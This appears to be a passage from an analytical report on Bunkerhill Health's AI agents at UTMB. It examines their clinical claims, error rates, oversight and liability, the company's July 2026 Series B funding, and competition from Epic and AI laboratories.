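Fierce Healthcare attributes the 11.7% figure to UTMB's early results. At that rate, the programme's early volume of about 450 scans a month would yield about 53 patients, at least five times the five to ten that VentureBeat reported as high-risk. The two figures may measure different things. The larger could include all untreated patients with a calcium score of at least 100, and the smaller only those with the most calcium.

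The rate is plausible. In NOTIFY-1, the Stanford algorithm flagged calcium of any amount in 20% of patients who had never had a statin prescription, and a lower share would be expected to have significant calcium. It is unclear whether UTMB counted patients before or after a person confirmed their scores. UTMB said the findings triggered follow-up, but not how many patients staff reached, how many saw a doctor or how many started treatment.

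The company's most striking example is the patient who had a triple bypass. According to Bunkerhill Health, the calcium agent flagged this patient, who was "at imminent risk of a heart attack", in its first month, and his care team credits the early detection with saving his life. A calcium score estimates risk over years, so it could not have shown by itself that a heart attack was imminent, but the tests that followed could have revealed dangerous blockages.

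UTMB has published two similar patient stories, possibly about the same man. In February 2026, UTMB Health described a patient whose health had been gradually declining and whose heart symptoms came to light only after the software flagged his scan. A July feature from UTMB (2026), sponsored content produced with *Texas Monthly*, describes David Hirsch, a police officer who had a CT scan of his lungs and then received a letter "out of the blue" recommending that he see a cardiologist. The cardiologist found a blockage in one of the main arteries of his heart. In both accounts, a procedure successfully restored blood flow, but neither calls it a triple bypass.

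Hirsch's cardiologist, Hani Jneid, said that without the software the disease would have gone unnoticed for some time and Hirsch could have died suddenly. That is a reasonable judgement about a patient with severe disease, though nobody can know what would have happened. A patient who was already getting worse, like the one in the February account, might soon have seen a doctor anyway. To judge the programme, another hospital would also need to know how many patients received letters, had invasive tests and turned out not to need a procedure.

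### Lung nodules

A lung nodule is a small spot on the lung, usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. Guidelines recommend repeat scans or a biopsy, depending on the nodule's size and the patient's risk. UTMB's agent looks for incidental nodules on CT scans and tries to make sure each patient gets the right follow-up.

Handling urgent cases 80% faster could mean cutting the time from 50 days to 10, which might matter a great deal for a growing cancer, or from five days to one. If the 80% is an increase in speed, 10 days would fall only to about 5.6. Bunkerhill has not said whether it measures the time to a message, an appointment or a diagnosis. The company gave the same 80% in January and July, so the July figure may repeat an early result.

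The significance of doubling guideline-based follow-up depends on UTMB's starting rate. ACCC's *Creating a Community-Wide Safety Net with Centralized Tracking and Management*, an article from an association of cancer centres, puts appropriate follow-up of incidental nodules at 36%. Doubling that rate to 72% would be a large improvement, but doubling a rate of 10% would still leave 80% of patients without appropriate follow-up.

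*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Safety Net for Incidentally Identified Lung Nodules*, a study at another large hospital, includes the kind of detail missing from UTMB's figures. Software processed 76,507 radiology reports and found 389 incidental nodules. Staff had already followed up 272 of them appropriately (70%), so that rate could not have doubled. Nobody had documented follow-up for the other 117, of which 67 were larger than 8 millimetres. The software's alerts led to 43 extra appointments and three procedures.

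That supports Bunkerhill's argument that hospitals lose track of important findings. The software went through tens of thousands of reports to produce a few dozen appointments. The work may still be worthwhile if it finds a few cancers early, particularly since computers do most of the reading.

### Waits for a kidney specialist

UTMB's kidney agent ranks patients by severity, moves urgent cases up and sends some less urgent ones to telemedicine. Ranking alone can't shorten the average wait. If three patients have appointments in 10, 20 and 30 days, the average is 20 days whichever patient goes first. A fall of more than half in the average wait must have come from something else, such as telemedicine, extra appointments or fewer referrals.

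An invented example shows how telemedicine could produce it. Suppose 100 patients each wait 60 days for the clinic, and the hospital moves 60 of them to telemedicine appointments with a 10-day wait. The average falls to 30 days:

(60 × 10 + 40 × 60) ÷ 100 = 30

The 40 patients still waiting for the clinic, who may include the sickest, are seen no sooner than before. If the hospital reported only the average, they would appear to have benefited too.

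The change could still help patients. Sixty people get advice 50 days earlier and may avoid a long journey. If telemedicine takes less of the specialists' time, the clinic can also see the other 40 sooner. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation found that many new patients referred to kidney specialists had low-risk disease and did not need to come in. Duke instead let primary care doctors ask a specialist for advice based on the patient's record. UTMB (2026) describes a similar system for its own less urgent referrals.

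UTMB could settle the question by publishing wait times for urgent clinic patients before and after the change, and the number of telemedicine patients who later needed a clinic visit. If many did, a second wait would have offset some of the time saved at the start.

### Added billing

American hospitals earn more for treating sicker patients, but only if the records and billing codes show how sick they were. A doctor might treat a patient for both pneumonia and malnutrition but fail to document the malnutrition properly. If an agent finds the omission, the hospital can collect money it has earned. Bunkerhill says UTMB's added revenue came from matching billing codes to the care delivered.

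The same kind of agent could also suggest diagnoses that the record barely supports. An insurer could then demand its money back, and overbilling Medicare can bring penalties. If UTMB's agent looks only for missing codes, not unsupported ones, its changes will nearly always raise revenue, whether or not they make the bills more accurate. An independent coder could check a random sample of the changes for both missing and unsupported codes.

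The first month may also have been unusually good if the agent worked through a backlog. Even if the gain lasts, insurers and taxpayers pay for it, so it helps UTMB's finances without making care cheaper.

### Error rates in other hospitals

Few researchers have tested language models on real patient data, as Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. The available studies do not cover Carebricks, but they give an idea of the mistakes to expect from agents that read records or rank patients.

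*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an agent on the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers compared its answers to 469 questions about individual patients with an expert consensus, and a senior haematologist classified the differences. The agent made 57 errors (12.2%), and the experts disagreed among themselves at a similar rate (13.6%). However, 33 of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the experts' 64 disagreements.

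Those 33 errors are 7% of the answers. If a calcium agent had to answer three questions per patient and got each wrong independently at that rate, about 20% of patients would have at least one serious error in their chart review. The true figure is probably lower, since checking for a statin is easier than piecing together years of cancer treatment. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), a study at a Tokyo hospital, found that an agent connected to the EHR was nearly perfect at simple retrieval tasks but had trouble with complex ones.

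The most relevant study on ranking referrals is *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, which compared 23 language models. UTMB says it uses this kind of technology in rheumatology, among other specialties. The best models performed within the range reported for people, who often disagree about urgency. Larger, more expensive models did better with simple instructions, but more elaborate instructions helped the weaker models so much that price no longer predicted accuracy. A hospital therefore needs to test each agent with its actual instructions, even if it trusts the underlying model.

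Results were weaker for emergency triage in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, a study of 39,375 past cases at a Greek university hospital. The best two of seven models chose the same urgency level as the doctors 61.7% of the time. Some of the disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes, and newer models may do better. The agreement rate also counts overrating and underrating urgency equally, although overrating mainly wastes time and underrating can delay treatment for a heart attack.

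### Whether staff catch the mistakes

Hospitals usually rely on human review to catch an agent's errors, but people can trust software too much. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions some of the doctors saw, and those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial took place in Pakistan in mid-2025. The trial shows that training doesn't fully protect doctors, but it didn't measure how often hospital staff would approve a wrong output.

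Results from live use are harder to interpret because nobody has planted known errors to check against. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed a language model inside an EHR for four and a half months and used clinicians' feedback to track which answers they accepted. A high acceptance rate might mean that the answers were good or that busy staff didn't check them.

Staff can also ignore the software. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* describes a trial in which an AI alert prompted an early consultation with a kidney specialist. The specialists made 270 recommendations in 121 consultations, but the treating clinicians followed few of them. Acute kidney injury rates in the two groups, 42% and 36%, did not differ significantly. The trial concerned sudden kidney damage rather than the clinic referrals that UTMB ranks, but it is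 a reason to measure patients' health as well as how soon a specialist gets involved.

UTMB regularly tests its calcium algorithm and its radiologists, but it has not described a similar test for the people who approve an agent's reading of the chart.

A nurse who reviews only the patients at the top of an agent's list will also miss any urgent patients the agent ranked too low. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50 of 1,000 referrals are urgent and the agent ranks five of them as routine. A nurse who checks the top 100 will see none of the five. She would also have to check at least a random sample of the other 900, and checking all of them would remove much of the time saved.

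### Responsibility for a patient ranked too low

UTMB illustrates its ranking technology with two patients waiting for a colonoscopy. One is a 45-year-old due for routine screening, and the other has abdominal pain and unusual bleeding. The algorithm gives the second patient priority.

Suppose the second patient's referral letter leaves out the bleeding, which appears only in a nurse's note of a phone call. The agent reads the letter and ranks him as routine, and he waits three months before a doctor finds cancer. The referring doctor wrote an incomplete letter, but the hospital chose which records the agent would read, and Bunkerhill's staff may have written its instructions. Perhaps nobody at the hospital looked at the ranking.

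In the United States, the patient would usually sue the doctors or the hospital for negligence and might also try to sue the software company over a defective product. The contract between the hospital and the company could determine which of them ultimately paid. UTMB is a state institution with partial immunity under Texas law, so a patient there may find it harder to win compensation than one at a private hospital.

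UTMB says doctors stay in charge. McCaffrey told Fierce Healthcare that the heart screening programme finds information, but physicians judge it and manage the patient. An AI Council oversees AI deployment across the institution, according to UTMB's *Exploring AI’s role in health care with Dr. Peter McCaffrey*.

Physician review makes unnecessary heart surgery unlikely, but it gives patients less protection against being ranked too low in a queue. A doctor will eventually see the man with the bleeding, but the delay will already have harmed him. UTMB has not said publicly whether a clinician approves each ranking.

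A hospital could reduce the risk by telling the referring doctor how the agent ranked the case for urgency, so the doctor could object. It could also store the text the agent read, the reasons it gave, the model version and the name of anyone who approved the ranking. Without those records, it would be hard to tell later whether the letter, the instructions or the model caused the mistake.

### A trial that could test the agents

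A trial of referral ranking should compare whole clinics. If researchers used the agent for only half the patients in one queue, moving some of them up would make the other half wait longer, and the comparison would exaggerate the agent's benefit.

A health system new to Carebricks could introduce the agent one specialty at a time, in random order. Researchers would compare each clinic with its own earlier results and with clinics that had not started. Specialists who could not see the agent's rankings would read the referrals and decide which patients were urgent. The main measure could be the share of urgent patients who waited more than two weeks.

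A simple trial would need about 200 urgent patients in each group to detect a fall in that share from 20% to 10%, or about 4,000 referrals per group if 5% of referrals were urgent. A trial that randomised whole clinics would need more, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar waits.

The researchers should also count patients ranked too low or too high and any harm that followed. *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, a plan for a review of the field, lists these as safety outcomes to collect. For patients sent to telemedicine, the researchers should record how many later needed a clinic visit or went to hospital. They could test the staff who review the rankings by adding fictional referrals with deliberately wrong rankings and counting how many the staff approved.

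Trials on this scale are feasible. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in under three months, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Hospitals can also pay for such research themselves, as Duke did for *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a study of a record-search tool. For Carebricks, independent researchers should choose the measures before the launch and publish results from every clinic, including any where waits got longer.

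## July 2026: the Series B round and the market it entered

Bunkerhill Health disclosed its Series B on 16 July 2026, before anyone had published a controlled study of its agents. Khosla Ventures led the $25 million round, and existing investors Sequoia, Felicis, Optum Ventures and Y Combinator also invested. Bunkerhill put its $55 million funding total in the headline of its press release but left out the size of the new round, which Garfinkle reported in *Fortune* the same day.

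The company did not disclose its valuation, how much each investor paid, or what share of the company the investors received. If they bought between 10% and 20%, a common range for a Series B, their $25 million implies that the whole company was worth between $125 million and $250 million.

### From the seed round to the Series B

| Round | Date | Amount | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2023 | $6.5 million | Led by Sequoia |
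| Series A and any other early money | Series A in 2023 | About $23.5 million, by subtraction | Felicis joined in the Series A |
| Series B | Disclosed July 2026 | $25 million | Led by Khosla Ventures, with Sequoia, Felicis, Optum Ventures and Y Combinator |

The $23.5 million figure for the Series A is correct only if the published totals are complete. Wellfound's *Bunkerhill Health Funding Information* lists a single Series A of $30 million, which a Wellfound job advert dates to March 2023. That equals everything Bunkerhill had raised before the Series B, so Wellfound has probably combined the seed round with the Series A. Standout's recruiting profile, *Bunkerhill is building the System of Action for Health Systems*, gives a similar total of $30.4 million. Any money from Y Combinator in 2019 would also have to be subtracted from the $23.5 million, so the Series A was probably a little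 smaller.

Bunkerhill raised two rounds in 2023, the year of NOTIFY-1 and the company's first FDA clearance, and raised its next round about three years later.

The round may have closed some weeks before the announcement. Standout's undated profile describes it as just closed, and a search index dates a copy of the profile to May. This is weak evidence, because the index also dates copies of other pages to May even though they mention events in July. Garfinkle wrote only that the round had closed recently.

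### Revenue and staff

Felicis says Bunkerhill's revenue grew 20-fold "last year". The Next Web's *Bunkerhill Health raised $55M to put AI agents to work inside hospitals* reports that Khandwala gave the same figure and said the company had signed more than a dozen health systems in that time. Standout reports growth from $200,000 to $10 million in a year, a 50-fold increase.

Both figures could be right if they cover different periods. Revenue could have grown 20-fold from $200,000 in 2024 to $4 million in 2025, then reached an annual rate of $10 million by mid-2026. If they cover the same year, at least one is wrong, because revenue that grew 20-fold to $10 million would have started at $500,000, not $200,000. Felicis is also imprecise about dates elsewhere. It credits the company with seven new FDA clearances last year, but only five of the company's nine clearances came in 2025, and no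 12-month period contains more than six.

Startups also count revenue in different ways. Some report what customers paid over the past year, while others multiply the latest month by 12 or include contracts that have not started. Bunkerhill has not published accounts that show which method it used.

Still, $10 million is plausible. It comes to about $670,000 for each of the 15 health systems on Carebricks. Most of it cannot come from Medicare's payment for calcium analysis. Even if hospitals passed on the full $15.50 for each of the 200,000 scans the platform processes a year, Bunkerhill would receive only $3.1 million.

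If Standout's starting figure is right, the company was earning $200,000 a year when it was about five years old and had an FDA-cleared product. That is less than the top salary of $245,000 it now advertises through Y Combinator. Such low revenue supports the founders' account of how hard single algorithms were to sell. It also means that most customers are new, and few can have reached a decision on renewing their contracts.

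Standout counts 24 full-time employees at Bunkerhill, seven of them in engineering, while Y Combinator lists a team of 30. The counts may date from different months, or the larger one may include contractors. On revenue of $10 million, either count would mean more than $330,000 per person, which is healthy for a software company. But Bunkerhill has about one engineer for every two of its 15 health-system customers, and its staff do much of the work of building each agent.

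### What the money is for

Bunkerhill plans to help health systems build a wider range of agents and to improve its governance, monitoring and safeguards. It has not published a budget or hiring target for either goal. It appears to have announced no new customers, products or clearances between the July round and early December 2026, although that is not unusual for a small private company.

The money seems to be mainly for growth. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including taxes and benefits, $25 million would pay for a team of 30 for more than three years, or a team of 90 for about 13 months. These rough estimates exclude revenue and computing costs.

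Bunkerhill will have to divide its staff between building new agents and improving monitoring. If each of its 15 health systems had 22 agents, as UTMB does, Bunkerhill would have 330 to monitor and retest. Customers have their own reasons to insist on that monitoring and retesting. The Next Web reports that a former research director is suing Mayo Clinic, one of the 15, over its AI oversight, but does not connect the case to Bunkerhill.

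### Why the investors bought

Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, argued in the press release that healthcare AI's bottleneck "was never the technology" but getting a health system to run it. He said Bunkerhill already had customers that most companies would need years to win. He told Garfinkle that hospitals used to find software a pain, but that every hospital system is now trying to adopt AI.

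These arguments are in tension, because if hospitals are eager to buy AI, Bunkerhill's competitors will also find it easier to sell to them. The argument is stronger if hospitals want to buy agents but still struggle to use them. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) puts the share of health systems that have deployed agentic AI at only 3%. The United States has roughly 600 health systems, so 3% would be about 18, barely more than the number of Bunkerhill's own customers. The figure may reflect a strict definition of deployment or an older survey, but most of the market is probably still open.

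Alfred Lin, who led Sequoia's seed investment, told Garfinkle that he is drawn to industries with regulatory capture, in which established companies influence the rules to protect themselves. He compared healthcare with the markets that Airbnb, Uber and DoorDash entered. The comparison is limited because Uber and Airbnb often started operating before cities had decided whether to allow them, whereas Bunkerhill went through the FDA and Medicare.

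Regulation can protect a company that already has FDA clearance for calcium scoring, because a new competitor needs its own. It gives much less protection to agents that may not need clearance. Competitors' customers can also use the Medicare code.

Felicis says it invested because it believes one platform can handle many of a hospital's problems. Felicis, Sequoia and Y Combinator already owned shares. Existing investors know the company well, but they also benefit when a new round raises the value of their shares. Wellfound does not list Khosla Ventures among the earlier investors, so its decision to invest is better evidence that an outsider found the business attractive.

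Optum Ventures has a more complicated interest. It is the investment arm of Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, which also employs doctors and owns a large health insurer. The insurer could save money if calcium screening prevents heart attacks among its members. But Bunkerhill's agents also help hospitals get treatments approved and find missing billing codes. Both can increase what insurers pay, so Optum's stake in Bunkerhill could gain value from work that costs the insurer money.

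A hospital might also worry that an insurer's parent company owns part of the business that reads the hospital's records. Owning shares does not give Optum access to patient data, and there is no public sign that it has such access. A hospital can still ask for a contract that bars this access and requires notice if Optum increases its stake.

### Other deals in 2026

The round was modest compared with several others that year.

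| Company | Amount | Round | What its software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apella | $80 million | Series B shares and debt | Tracks what happens in operating rooms |
| Knit Health | $35 million | Series A | Builds a "world model", a kind of AI simulation, for health systems |
| Prosper AI | $30 million | Series A | Schedules patients, checks their insurance and handles billing |
| Bunkerhill Health | $25 million | Series B | Runs agents that review records and scans and start follow-up |
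| Confido Health | $12.5 million | Series A extension | Handles calls and paperwork for outpatient practices |

Apella's $80 million total includes venture debt (loans to startups), according to AuntMinnie's *Apella raises $80M to roll out more ambient AI in hospitals*, so the company sold less than $80 million in shares. Knit Health and Prosper AI each raised more in a Series A than the $25 million Bunkerhill raised in its Series B, according to Parduhn's *Knit Health CEO on the AI startup building healthcare's connective tissue* (2026) and Pennic's *Prosper AI Raises $30M to Scale Patient Access Automation* (2026).

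Bunkerhill calls its product a "system of action", and Confido Health's chief executive uses similar language in AlleyWatch's *Confido Health Raises $12.5M to Expand CareOS* (2026), describing a shift from "systems of record to systems of action". Both companies automate prior authorisation. They do not yet compete for most customers, because Confido serves about 3,200 providers in outpatient practices and grows partly through the private equity firms that own those practices.

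Aidoc, whose software also reads scans, is a closer competitor with far more money. It secured its second $150 million investment in less than a year, according to Rock Health's *H1 2026 funding and market overview* (2026). Each investment was six times the size of Bunkerhill's Series B.

The median US digital health deal in the first half of 2026 was $14 million, according to Rock Health, an investment and advisory firm that tracks the sector. Twenty deals of $100 million or more accounted for 45% of the $7.4 billion raised, which raised the overall average. The other 224 deals averaged about $18 million, somewhat less than Bunkerhill's $25 million round.

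There is no reliable total for health AI funding alone in 2026. Rock Health stopped labelling startups "AI-enabled" because so many now use AI that the label was no longer useful. The nearest figure is for all US digital health companies, which raised $11.1 billion in 358 deals in the first nine months (Pennic, *Rock Health Q3 2026 Market Update*, 2026). AI companies took the largest share of the $14.2 billion raised in 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *JPM26*, 2026). If they took at least half of the 2026 money, health AI raised at least $5.5 billion in nine months, and Bunkerhill's round was less than 0.5% of that.

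### Whether there are too many startups

Garfinkle wrote that the amount of money going into startups that automate healthcare administration had given her pause, and asked Lin whether there were too many. He said too many was better than too few, because competition would let the best ones last. That is a comfortable position for a venture investor, who can lose money on most companies and still profit from one big success, but a hospital has to replace the software and retrain its staff if the company it picks fails.

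Khandwala answered that most companies still solve one narrow problem and that Bunkerhill had moved beyond that. In effect, he agreed that hospitals have too many suppliers but argued that his company is part of the solution. UTMB's Peter McCaffrey conceded that there may be an AI bubble overall but called the need in healthcare "extremely legitimate". Even if he is right, investors can still overpay for companies that try to meet that need.

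Investors have already become more selective. Digital health companies worldwide completed 228 deals in the second quarter of 2026, the fewest in over a decade and a third of the 2022 peak (Pennic, 2026, *CB Insights Q2 2026 State of Digital Health Report*). They raised $5.7 billion, 37% of which went to one AI drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. The drop in deals does not reduce the number of startups already selling to hospitals, at least until the weaker ones run out of money.

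Hospitals are cutting AI vendors too. In HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster*, a chief executive in the billing industry attributes much of the cutting to poor returns on AI. The cuts help companies that can replace several tools with one platform, as Bunkerhill says it can. They help Epic even more, because its software is already installed.

### Epic as supplier and competitor

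Epic's Agent Factory lets health systems make their own AI agents. In October 2026 Epic launched Connectors, which lets those agents and Epic's ready-made ones find information and perform tasks in other companies' software (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits, partly to reduce appointment delays (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). All of this overlaps with what Carebricks does.

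Bunkerhill's agents usually need data from Epic's records, so the company cannot simply avoid Epic. In 2027, Epic plans to open connections that let outside agents work with its system and its own agents work with other systems. In *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, Deans (2026) describes a debate over which tasks outside software may perform, who controls access and who pays as traffic grows. A fee for each request would make it expensive to run agents that search thousands of charts to find a few patients.

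For *The Epic Effect* (2026), Redesign Health surveyed 112 executives at health systems that use Epic. Of these, 71% said they chose Epic's products whenever possible, and 91% were confident that its AI would match the best from outside suppliers. Almost half said they would buy an outside product only if it delivered a significantly higher return than Epic's.

Even so, 64% said they were likely to buy from a startup with three or fewer customers. They rated imaging AI as the area where outside companies could compete best, and 44% chose it as one of the best openings for a startup. Clinical decision support, which is closer to what an agent that reads charts does, ranked near the bottom.

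Judging by these answers, Epic threatens Bunkerhill's agents more than its scan algorithms. This is a problem for Bunkerhill because it moved from algorithms to agents in order to grow. A hospital could license the calcium algorithm from Bunkerhill and have an Epic agent check the patient's medication and send the message. Bunkerhill would then be back to selling single algorithms, which had brought in little revenue before.

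The survey has limits. Redesign Health, which MedCity News (2026) describes as a venture firm, has an interest in where startups can succeed. Only 8% of respondents worked for academic systems, which include some of Bunkerhill's best-known customers. The survey ended in March 2026, before Epic launched Connectors. Executives also may not buy what they say they would.

Other evidence suggests that Epic's lead is less secure. In a survey of more than 60 technology leaders, 74% called reliance on their EHR supplier an obstacle to their AI plans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress*. Qventus, which ran the survey, sells AI to hospitals and so benefits from that conclusion. But in *What Epic still can't replace* (Bruce, 2026), technology leaders at Penn Medicine and Seattle Children's also described areas where outside tools still beat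 Epic's.

Hospitals do not necessarily use the features in their EHR. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, held off on 50 of Epic's AI features so that it could introduce them gradually with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Bunkerhill may compete best with Epic by providing people along with its software, since a hospital without engineers may prefer a supplier that watches how its staff work and builds the agent for them.

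### AI laboratories

Other companies share even that advantage. Rock Health reports that well-funded startups such as Commure and Qualified Health also send engineers to work inside customers' organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the language models many of these products rely on, have started to do the same and are building life sciences teams.

OpenAI already sells directly to hospitals. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that its ChatGPT for Healthcare gained a connection to Epic in September 2026. UTMB's calcium programme has used an OpenAI model to read doctors' notes, so OpenAI can supply part of an agent's work and compete for the rest. Khosla, whose firm led Bunkerhill's round, also backed OpenAI early and could profit whichever company a hospital chose.

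A general-purpose model connected to patient records could take over much of the chart review that Carebricks agents do. It would not replace an FDA-cleared calcium measurement, and a hospital would still have to write the rules, test the results and decide who contacts the patient. Better models could make Bunkerhill's agents cheaper and more accurate, but they would do the same for its competitors' agents. Bunkerhill would therefore need to keep customers through its connections to hospitals' systems, its cleared algorithms and the quality of its follow-up.
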